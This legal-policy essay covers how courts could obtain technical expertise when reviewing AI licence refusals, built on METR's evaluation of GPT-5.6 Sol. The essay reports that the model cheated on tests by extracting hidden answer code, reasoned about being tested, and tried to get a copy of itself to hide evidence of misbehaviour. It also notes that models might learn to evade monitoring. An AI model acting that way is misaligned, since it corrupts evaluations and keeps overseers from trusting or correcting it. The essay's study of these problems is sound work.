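On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could know a model nearly as well as its makers do, which would make them attractive to a court. But both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

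Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting firm, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, was to lead the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide reported that some evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. On 15 October Anthropic announced a second arrangement, with six METR employees. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms of these arrangements vary a good deal.

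| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk staff have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticize in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A narrow review, of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
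| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, for a team of six over four months | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable |

METR's terms are the most generous, but they leave gaps that would matter in court. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because the evaluators may also work for other developers, though it may share the architecture when the stakes justify doing so. An evaluator who had spent months at Anthropic might therefore not have seen the evidence a court would need to decide whether a new model was only a retrained copy of a licensed one. The six evaluators are also not allowed to share what they learn with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects,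 so the court could not call on another member of METR instead.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has a different weakness. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but thought the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that the main AI companies signed in September, and did not mention the promise.

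Employees' willingness to talk matters too. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of them said his former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

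Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect. The law gives bank examiners their access, and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them. Banks also have far more examiners than Anthropic has evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people could not audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

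An embedded evaluator would therefore be better as a witness than as a neutral expert. If an AGI authority sued Anthropic, either side could ask a METR evaluator to testify about what the company knew and when. The evaluator would have first-hand knowledge, and the lawyers could cross-examine them about any dependence on the company. Letting the same person advise the judge in private would be hard to defend, because their next project might depend on the company's goodwill. It is also doubtful that experience at one laboratory qualifies someone to judge its competitor.

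A court can sometimes order the access that a neutral expert needs. *Scientists as Experts Serving the Court* (Rubinfeld and Cecil, 2018) describes a price-fixing case against makers of glass containers in which Rubinfeld was the court's economist. The manufacturers' expert said that prices varied too much for all the buyers to sue as one group. Further evidence-gathering covered manufacturing costs, which both sides' experts had avoided. Rubinfeld used this evidence to show that a separate equation for each type of container, such as wine bottles or pickle jars, explained the prices best, and the judge divided the buyers accordingly. A judge trying a case about an unlicensed model could similarly order the company to let the court's expert test the model, on the company's premises if necessary. The expert's access would then come from the court. This approach would not work in an ordinary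 challenge to a licence refusal.

### Checking for conflicts

For AI experts, a conflicts questionnaire of the kind recommended after the breast implant litigation would need to cover:

- jobs with any AI company in the past five years, and job offers or applications still open;
- shares, options or fund holdings in AI companies, including shares kept from an earlier job;
- research money, free computing or special access to models from a company, its founders or its main investors;
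- confidentiality agreements, and who can end the expert's access;
- work for the AGI authority, including help in designing its tests;
- public statements about the company, the model or how fast AI should advance.

A judge who excluded everyone with any tie to disclose would have almost nobody left. It seems better to exclude only people who have a current financial interest in a party or its competitors, or who took part in the disputed tests. The others could disclose their ties and let the parties argue about them. Excluding people for perhaps two years after they leave a company would be reasonable. Knowledge goes out of date quickly in this field, and a much longer period would exclude the people whose knowledge is recent.

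Shares deserve particular attention because an expert who had never worked for the company in court might still gain a good deal if a ruling against it made their shares in another laboratory more valuable. A similar problem arises with nonprofits whose donors made their money in AI, or with evaluators who want contracts from several companies.

The questionnaire will miss some biases, such as loyalty to one school of thought in a divided field. To find someone whom both sides might trust, the judge could ask each side's expert to name researchers whose work they respect but disagree with, and look for names on both lists. If the lists have no names in common, the judge would probably learn more from two experts with different views who write one report explaining where they disagree than from one expert who claims to have no view.

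### Paying experts and keeping the list

Hess describes three imperfect ways that courts have paid technical advisors. The parties can agree to pay, but this makes the judge dependent on them. The judge can appoint the advisor under Rule 706 and use its payment terms, but that rule is meant for expert witnesses. In unusual circumstances, the judiciary's central office can pay. According to Rubinfeld and Cecil, the federal courts have not agreed to pay for another panel like the one on breast implants.

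In AI, who pays the experts also affects where they come from. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators lacked a viable business model. If the laboratories become their main customers, courts will have fewer independent people to choose from. A public fund could pay a modest retainer to a dozen or so specialists who agreed to take no laboratory money while on the list, plus a daily fee when a judge called on them. The fund would cost little compared with one large lawsuit, but it would not match AI companies' salaries, so it would mostly attract academics and people at nonprofits.

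The Justice Department would be a poor choice to maintain the list because it would usually represent the authority in court. *The Uncertain Future of Forensic Science* (Mnookin, 2018) describes the National Commission on Forensic Science, which the department created with the government's standards institute. Judge Jed Rakoff, the commission's only federal judge, resigned in January 2015 after the department decided by itself that one subject was outside the commission's scope. He returned when the department backed down, but in 2017 the Attorney General declined to renew the commission. The Federal Judicial Center would be more independent of the parties, although it gave way on the climate chapter when politicians threatened its budget. A scientific society with its own money, as AAAS had for CASE, may be safer still if that money does not come from AI companies.

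### Clearing experts to read secret files

A judge can protect ordinary trade secrets by limiting who reads them, but some evidence in an AGI case, such as a working method for making a pathogen, might be classified. The expert would then need a security clearance. The closest precedent is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978 to rule on government requests for foreign intelligence surveillance. Normally only the government appears before it.

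The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 gave the court amici curiae, or friends of the court. Its judges must designate at least five people in advance and can then appoint one to a particular case. Under the U.S. Code, the court "shall" appoint an amicus if a request presents "a novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. It "may" appoint one in any other instance, "including to provide technical expertise", but no rule requires the judges to hear from an engineer, however difficult the technology is.

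The first amicus, in September 2015, was Preston Burton, a criminal defense lawyer known for representing accused spies, according to The Intercept's *Secret Surveillance Court Picks First Outsider* (2015). The early choices were mostly lawyers, and technical specialists followed. Ben Johnson, co-founder of a security company, and Robert T. Lee, a digital forensics specialist, started in 2018, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae*. Two more technologists joined in 2021. *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, a page by the privacy group EPIC, lists twelve designated people as of 2023, five of whom had technical backgrounds.

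The court has appointed amici sparingly. Early on, it found five times that a compulsory appointment was not appropriate, though in three of those matters it appointed an amicus under its optional power. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reported that the court received 363 applications and certifications in 2023 and appointed no amicus. The prospect of an amicus may still have some effect. According to emptywheel's *In 2017 the Government Withdrew Three FISA Collection Requests* (2018), a post on a national security blog, the government dropped three requests in 2017 rather than face an amicus. Outsiders can hardly check that motive because the requests were secret.

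Secrecy also limits research on whether the amici help. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021) reviewed the amici's first five years. For the *Yale Law Journal*, Chin interviewed six current and former amici, two former judges and three former senior government lawyers. The interviewees know the court well but were describing their own work.

An amicus must be eligible for access to classified information. Under the statute, an amicus receives the government's application, relevant precedents and anything else the court considers relevant, but sees classified material only as far as national security allows. In January 2018 Congress let the court pay amici and technical experts. In April 2024 it required the court to appoint an amicus when reviewing the government's certifications for surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, unless the judges found this inappropriate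 or likely to cause undue delay.

Courts hearing AGI cases could follow the surveillance court in designating experts before any dispute arises, since a clearance can take months. But they should not treat technical help as optional, as that court does, because the technical question will often be the main one. The company would be in court, and its cleared lawyers could read and answer the expert's memorandum, so the expert would not have to stand in for a missing opponent, as an amicus at the surveillance court partly does.

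The AGI authority would be part of the executive branch, which also decides who gets a security clearance. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a President who wanted a licence refused could control both the agency and, indirectly, who may examine its reasons. Clearing a group of experts in advance would make it harder for the government to block one because of a particular case. Congress could also require the government to give a written reason, which the judge could read in private, whenever it withdrew a clearance from one of these experts.

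## Reviewing a licence refusal by an AGI authority, step by step

The AGI authority in this example, its statute and its refusal are invented, but the test results are real. METR (2026) published them on 26 June after evaluating OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and they show how much the answers from a single careful set of tests can differ.

### Bills that come close

The Trump administration opposes licensing, and its Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring a licence before a company releases a new model, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would need the department's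 approval before deploying the most advanced models. This approval is the nearest real equivalent of the invented licence. Advanced development would stop until the regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models, according to the sponsors' summary, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. If the Act left court review to the general law, a company that the department turned down could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act.

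The FRONTIER Act has more support and is more precise about courts. A bipartisan group introduced it in the House on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would license the independent organizations that check AI developers, not the models themselves. But the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the developer could ask for a fast hearing inside the government, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could sue only in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The summary mentions no technical help for either court.

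Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October that would let federal authorities block dangerous releases, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring dated 18 November 2026, lists several other proposals, including one from Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed for an independent AI safety agency. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, however, Congress probably could not stop the President from dismissing the agency's head. The firm expects the new Democratic majorities to press for legislation, but considers its scope and timing uncertain because government is divided.

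The example below uses the FRONTIER Act's route through the courts, so the case starts before one trial judge. The judge can appoint an advisor but must normally decide on the administrative record.

### One model, three figures

Suppose the statute requires the authority to refuse a licence for any model that "completes, at least half the time, software tasks of more than 24 hours", meaning tasks that would take a skilled person that long. METR calls this kind of measurement a 50 percent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it does not measure how long the AI runs. METR gives a model many tasks with known human completion times, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

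GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods instead of solving the problem. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its interim submissions that revealed what the final tests would check. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these runs.

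| Treatment of the runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given, because the figure is far beyond what the tests measure reliably |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This gives the model no credit for work it did not do. But it also treats a run in which the model cheated as evidence that it could not have succeeded honestly, so the figure may be too low.

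Dropping the runs avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. The resulting interval is from under two working days to nearly six working years. The 71-hour figure may also be too high, because a model may be most likely to cheat on the tasks it cannot do.

Counting cheating as success measures whether the model gets an accepted result by any means. This gives a figure of over 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* likened the increase from 11.3 hours to a scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

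METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and concluded that the model was probably not far beyond its rivals.

Suppose the authority tests a new model, gets these results and refuses a licence because 71 is more than 24. The developer sues, pointing out that the standard method gives 11.3.

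If the uncertainty around each estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is above 24 hours is roughly one in eight by the developer's method and nine in ten by the authority's. Each side's conclusion is fairly secure if its method is right, and ordinary statistical error explains little of the gap between the estimates. A judge who thought the two methods equally good would put the chance at about 51 percent, which would not help decide the case. The outcome therefore depends on which runs to count, and that is partly a question of law.

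### Whether cheating "completes" a task

The judge decides what "completes" means, and since *Loper Bright* must find the best reading without deferring to the authority. The developer would argue that a student who copies the answer key has not completed the exam. The authority might reply that Congress was worried about what a model can bring about, and that a model that breaks into a hidden file to get its result is hardly safer than one that does the work.

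The developer has the stronger argument on ordinary usage, but it only rules out the 270-hour figure, which the authority did not use. The word "completes" doesn't settle whether a run with cheating is a failure or a void attempt that provides no evidence.

A second legal question, who bears the burden of proof and to what standard, could decide the case without any science. If the statute requires strong proof from the developer that its model is under the limit, the developer loses on its own evidence, because its interval goes up to 40 hours. If the authority must prove to the same standard that the model is over the limit, the authority loses, because its interval goes down to 13 hours. Congress could have avoided this dispute with one sentence setting the burden and standard of proof. It could also have left the definition of "completes" to the authority's regulations.

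None of the four devices can supply the legal answer. A technical advisor could help the judge see what the choice involves by listing which runs would count under each reading of the statute. A Rule 706 expert could do the same from the witness stand but would add nothing more, and a special master has no better claim than the judge to interpret a statute. In a science court, the two sides could at least agree on descriptions of what the model did, instead of arguing about the word "cheating" when the question was whether the model opened a particular file.

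### What happened in the test

The number of runs that involved cheating is a question of fact, and so is whether the testers' instructions encouraged it. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. The court asks only whether the record contains evidence that a reasonable person could accept as support for the authority's findings. If the authority kept transcripts and explained why it flagged each run, the judge will almost certainly uphold its count, even if the developer's engineers would have flagged fewer.

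A Rule 706 expert could reread the transcripts and testify to a different number, but a court limited to the record could not use the testimony. If the authority instead sued over an unlicensed release, the expert could check a random sample of the flagged runs and say how many really were cheating, and a special master could sort thousands of runs into agreed and disputed ones. In the review of the licence refusal, a master could at most look for transcripts that the authority had left out of the record.

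The developer might try to reopen the facts by claiming that the refusal violates its freedom of speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect a licensing system like the authority's, which they call "approval regulation", to survive such a challenge even if the First Amendment protects AI development, because its procedures contain enough safeguards for developers. Judges disagree about whether someone who sues an agency on constitutional grounds may introduce evidence from outside the record. A judge who allowed it could also appoint a Rule 706 expert.

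Congress may change the rules on scientific evidence too. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists a House bill that went to the Judiciary Committee in June 2026. It would exclude from judicial review any evidence the court finds is not the product of reliable scientific methods. That would bring something like *Daubert* into agency cases. In this case it could exclude all the figures, because the evaluators who produced them called none of them robust. The result would then depend on who had the burden of proof. The judge would also need much more technical help, since deciding what is reliable is harder than deciding whether an agency explained its decision.

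The source of the evidence also matters. OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed and approved METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions and that it understood the review to cover only confidentiality. But it warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on secret information, and that nobody should treat the evaluation as formal oversight. If a developer relied on such a report in court, the authority would probably quote this warning. An authority with a legal right to test models would not need the developer's permission to publish.

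### From the test to the legal limit

The authority's central step was to infer from a set of runs, some of them spoiled, that the model can do 24-hour tasks half the time. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the judge asks whether the authority considered the important problems with that inference and explained it rationally. Judges defer most to predictions of this kind, but the agency that won *Baltimore Gas* had admitted its uncertainty.

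The problems with the decision are easy to see once someone has pointed them out. The authority departed from the standard method. Its own method left no data on several long tasks, which are the ones that show whether a model is over a 24-hour limit. Its interval includes figures well below the limit, and the evaluators' other evidence suggested that the model was unexceptional. None of this proves that the figure of 71 is wrong, but an authority that mentioned none of it has not given a rational account of its decision.

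A technical advisor is most useful at this point, because a generalist judge may not realize that removing the spoiled runs also removed the evidence on long tasks. The advisor can explain that from the record without taking sides. A Rule 706 expert would probably want to name the best estimate, which the court does not need. A special master would write findings, but the judge has no power to substitute them for the authority's.

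A science court could help only before the authority decides. The two sides would exchange statements such as "after the authority dropped the flagged runs, no results remained for the following tasks". The panel might well report that the evidence doesn't support any single figure. If the authority then refused the licence, it would have to explain the refusal in light of the report, which would give the judge something definite to review.

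### How much doubt to accept

Congress set the 24-hour limit, so neither the authority nor the judge can reopen it. But when the figures conflict, the authority still has to choose which mistake to risk. It could refuse a model that is really under the limit, which would lose the developer a great deal of money and deprive the public of the model's benefits, or it could license one that is really over. This is a policy choice, and the court checks only that the authority made it openly and for reasons the statute allows. Neither a Rule 706 expert nor an advisor has any special authority on it, and a panel of scientists should decline to rule on it.

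A numerical limit makes the choice look more technical than it is. Under the FRONTIER Act, the test is instead whether there is a present or impending risk that a model will contribute materially to a disaster, such as one that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people. With that wording, the Secretary clearly has a judgment to defend. With a limit of 24 hours, officials can present the same judgment as a measurement, and a judge could easily miss that they made it when choosing which runs to drop.

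### An order to the advisor

The judge in the licence case has good reason to appoint an advisor if the parties' briefs leave unclear why the same tests give 11.3 and 71. The order should follow the precautions that judges have recommended since *Reilly* and confine the advisor to the record. It might read:

> 1. The court proposes to appoint Dr. A, a statistician, as technical advisor. Either party may object within ten days.
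> 2. Within 14 days of appointment, the advisor will write a memorandum of no more than ten pages answering the questions below. The advisor will use only the administrative record and cite a page for each answer.
>    - How did the authority calculate a time horizon from the individual runs?
>    - Why did the estimate rise from 11.3 to 71 hours when the authority dropped the runs in which the model cheated?
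>    - Which long tasks then had no results left?
>    - What does the record contain about the longest tasks this test can measure reliably? Is 24 hours within that range?
>    - Where, if anywhere, did the authority answer the developer's objections on these points?
> 3. The advisor will not say which estimate is right, whether the model is dangerous, what the statute means or who should win.
> 4. The advisor will not run the model or discuss the case with anyone except the court.
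> 5. The advisor will send the memorandum to the court and both parties at the same time. Each party may file corrections of up to five pages within seven days.
> 6. The court will speak to the advisor only when lawyers for both parties are present. It will close the session to the public if the discussion would reveal dangerous information.
> 7. The advisor will file a sworn list of everything they read for the case.

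The judge asks for a statistician because the questions are about missing data, and statisticians who have never worked for an AI company are easy to find. Only the fourth question might need someone who knows how people build these tests, and the answer may be that the record contains nothing on the subject. Even that answer would be useful, because a legal limit above what the test can measure would be a serious flaw in the refusal.

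The last question matters most to the ruling because the court is reviewing the authority's reasoning. If the advisor reports that the authority dealt with the missing tasks on page 212, the case is nearly decided. The developer has a week to object if it thinks page 212 is about something else.

A judge could also ask the authority itself for a short explanation, which could only clarify the reasons already in the record. A page limit would be wise, because Judge Wald's court received 150 pages when it did this.

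### When to send the refusal back

If the written refusal reads, "The model's time horizon is 71 hours, which exceeds the statutory limit," the judge should send it back, because the authority chose one of several available figures and did not explain why.

Now suppose the explanation reads as follows. "We dropped the runs with cheating because a stolen answer does not show whether the model could have done the work. This left us without results on several long tasks, and the true figure could be as low as 13 hours. But the statute requires the applicant to show that its model is under the limit. The applicant has not shown this, because the figure could be as high as 40 hours even on its preferred method." The judge should uphold this refusal if the authority has read the burden of proof correctly. The judge need not know which estimate is right, or even think that 71 is a good one. This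 explanation would satisfy a court because it states the weakness of the evidence and gives a lawful reason for acting despite it.

Between these two extremes, the judge should look for an objection that the developer raised in time, that could have changed the result, and that the authority left unanswered. The judge should not send a refusal back merely because better tests were possible. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act does not generally require agencies to conduct their own studies. Still, the best response to a returned refusal would often be a new test. The authority could fix the bugs that the model exploited and rerun the spoiled tasks to get the missing data.

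Courts can send a decision back to the agency with or without cancelling it. Caputo discusses this choice for agencies that use AI to decide masses of benefit claims, where cancelling every decision could leave millions of people waiting. The choice matters less for a licence refusal, because the developer still has no licence if the judge cancels the refusal. Its application simply becomes undecided again. Cancelling an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would have a much larger effect, since the developer could release the model immediately. A judge who found only a gap in the explanation of such an order might leave it in force for a few weeks while the Secretary filled the gap.

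A well-known weakness of sending a case back is that the authority can refuse the licence again with better reasons. If its staff are capable, those reasons will be hard to fault.

### What the record leaves out

People who spend weeks testing a model learn things they never write down. They may notice that it gave up suspiciously early on one kind of task, or that a small change in the instructions doubled its score. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. The published summary covers this in one short sentence, but the people who read the transcripts would have a much better idea of whether the model behaved differently because it knew it was being tested.

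An advisor who may read only the record cannot recover this knowledge. A master searching the authority's files could find an omitted document but not an impression that nobody recorded. Letting lawyers question officials more freely would expose the staff to interrogation over every refusal. The law gives agencies some incentive to record their reasons, because an unwritten reason cannot support their decision, but no incentive to record doubts, which mostly help the other side.

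Congress could require the staff who ran the tests to sign, before the decision, a statement listing every set of instructions they tried, what they would test next with more time, and any disagreement among them about the result. METR's post is a fair model. In it, METR described its access, gave three conflicting figures when it could have published only the standard one, and named the limits on its independence. If an authority documented its own tests as frankly, a reviewing judge would have most of what an outside expert could have pointed out.

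The authority cannot find out everything either. METR noted that future models might misbehave less in tests because training had taught them to evade monitoring, and that an ordinary pre-release evaluation could not check this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. If the authority never had that access, neither the record nor any court-appointed expert can make up for the lack of it.

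### Seven weeks or three years

Judge Pointer's breast implant panel took three years, and the FDA's aspartame inquiry took more than six from the proposal for a board to the final decision. The research group Epoch AI reported in 2026 that the leading AI model changes about every seven weeks. If that rate holds, about 22 models would take the lead during a process as long as Pointer's and about 45 during one as long as the FDA's, and the developer would have abandoned the model in the lawsuit before either process ended.

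Mark and Scher see the same mismatch inside agencies. They think effective regulation is possible, but that agency procedure may prove too burdensome for a field that moves this fast. They consider the constraints on agency rulemaking the largest obstacle to a licensing system. Court review would add further delay. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would last 45 days if provisional and 90 if final, so many would expire before a court ruled on them. Some restrictions are even shorter. According to Yeni Şafak, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, which is barely enough time to choose an expert.

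Of the four devices, the technical advisor fits this timetable best. The order above allows 31 days from the proposed appointment to the parties' corrections, which leaves 18 days of a seven-week period for argument and a ruling. That is tight but possible if the court already has a list of candidates. A science court's exchange of statements might also take only a few weeks, provided the authority ran it while still considering the application. A full hearing before a panel, or a reference to a master followed by objections, would take too long for a dispute about one model.

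Speed matters less for legal questions than for measurements. A ruling on whether cheating "completes" a task, or on who has the burden of proof, would apply to every later model, while a ruling on whether this model's horizon was 11 hours or 71 would be worthless within a year. A judge with little time should therefore settle the legal questions carefully, even if the developer has moved on, and spend less time on the measurement. Courts can decide a dispute that has technically expired if it is likely to recur and always ends too soon for review.

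Delay can effectively defeat a developer's challenge, because the model loses most of its commercial value while the developer waits for a ruling. If a judge suspends the refusal during the lawsuit, the authority risks a release it cannot reverse, because nobody can recall a model once copies of it are public. Both sides are probably better off with a quick ruling from a judge who has modest technical help than with a slow ruling from one who has excellent help.

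### Caputo's alternatives

Caputo proposes that courts get technical help more cheaply by asking an AI system about an agency's decision. The system would cite the administrative record and show how the conclusion changes under different assumptions. A good answer in the licence case would be, "The refusal depends on excluding the runs that involved cheating. If those runs count as failures, the estimate is 11.3 hours." That is most of what the judge needs from an advisor, and it would take minutes. Caputo thinks existing systems can do the basic work, though they would need testing in each field.

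He acknowledges that AI systems invent plausible explanations, including ones that cite nonexistent evidence, and that people tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when their job is to check it. He proposes checking every citation and requiring people to give their own reasons instead of just approving an answer. He adds that AI's errors should be compared with those of human officials, who probably make mistakes more often than people expect.

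Checking citations works well against invented evidence, since a law clerk can open page 212 and see whether the passage is there, but it does not catch omissions. If the tool's answers don't mention the missing long tasks, the judge has no citation to check and no reason to be suspicious. The parties would notice, so the judge should send them the questions and the answers, as with an advisor's memorandum.

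The tools also have a problem specific to cases about AI. The best ones come from the companies that the authority would regulate, so the judge might be using a product of the developer in the lawsuit, or of a rival that would profit if the developer lost. A judge would also have reason to fear the behavior that spoiled METR's measurements. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included cheating and attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. It would be reckless to let such a model summarize the case against it without independent checks. It would be safer to use two tools from different companies, each working from the same record, although both might miss the same things.

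Caputo's other main proposal is "deference to audit". When an agency uses AI in its work, a court would stop deferring to the agency's expertise and ask whether it had tested its system properly. The agency would keep a file on the system's purpose, data, performance, stress tests and changes, and an independent body, perhaps government auditors or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would confirm that it had met the standards. A court would then presume that the technical parts of the decision were reasonable unless a challenger could point to a specific flaw.

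Caputo's rule covers AI tools that agencies use themselves, not models that they license, but it would apply to one part of the example. An authority with thousands of transcripts would probably use an AI system to flag the runs with cheating, and under the rule it would have to show how often that system missed cheating or flagged honest work. That is a better question for a judge than whether 300 particular flags were correct. A similar audit could cover the tools that judges use.

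METR's results are a reason for courts not to defer to every licence decision that rests on an audited test. METR followed its standard method, reported the alternatives and explained the weaknesses, so an auditor would probably have approved its work. Yet the highest figure was about 24 times the lowest, and METR trusted none of them. An audit can show that testers did what they said they did without showing that the test measures what the statute requires. A presumption in favor of audited methods would have protected a refusal based on 71 hours and a licence based on 11.3 hours equally well.

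The same instability would affect another of his ideas, that a big enough change in an AI system should trigger new procedures. A licensing statute could apply this idea by requiring a fresh licence when retraining raised a model's time horizon by, say, half. But a test that gives 11.3, 71 or 270 hours for the same unchanged model could not reliably detect an increase of that size.

A court could still use part of Caputo's rule by presuming that the authority's audited records, including the transcripts, flags and arithmetic, are accurate. It would not extend that presumption to the choice among the three figures. The authority would have to defend that choice in its own words, and the judge could spend their limited time on the one step in the refusal that an audit cannot verify.
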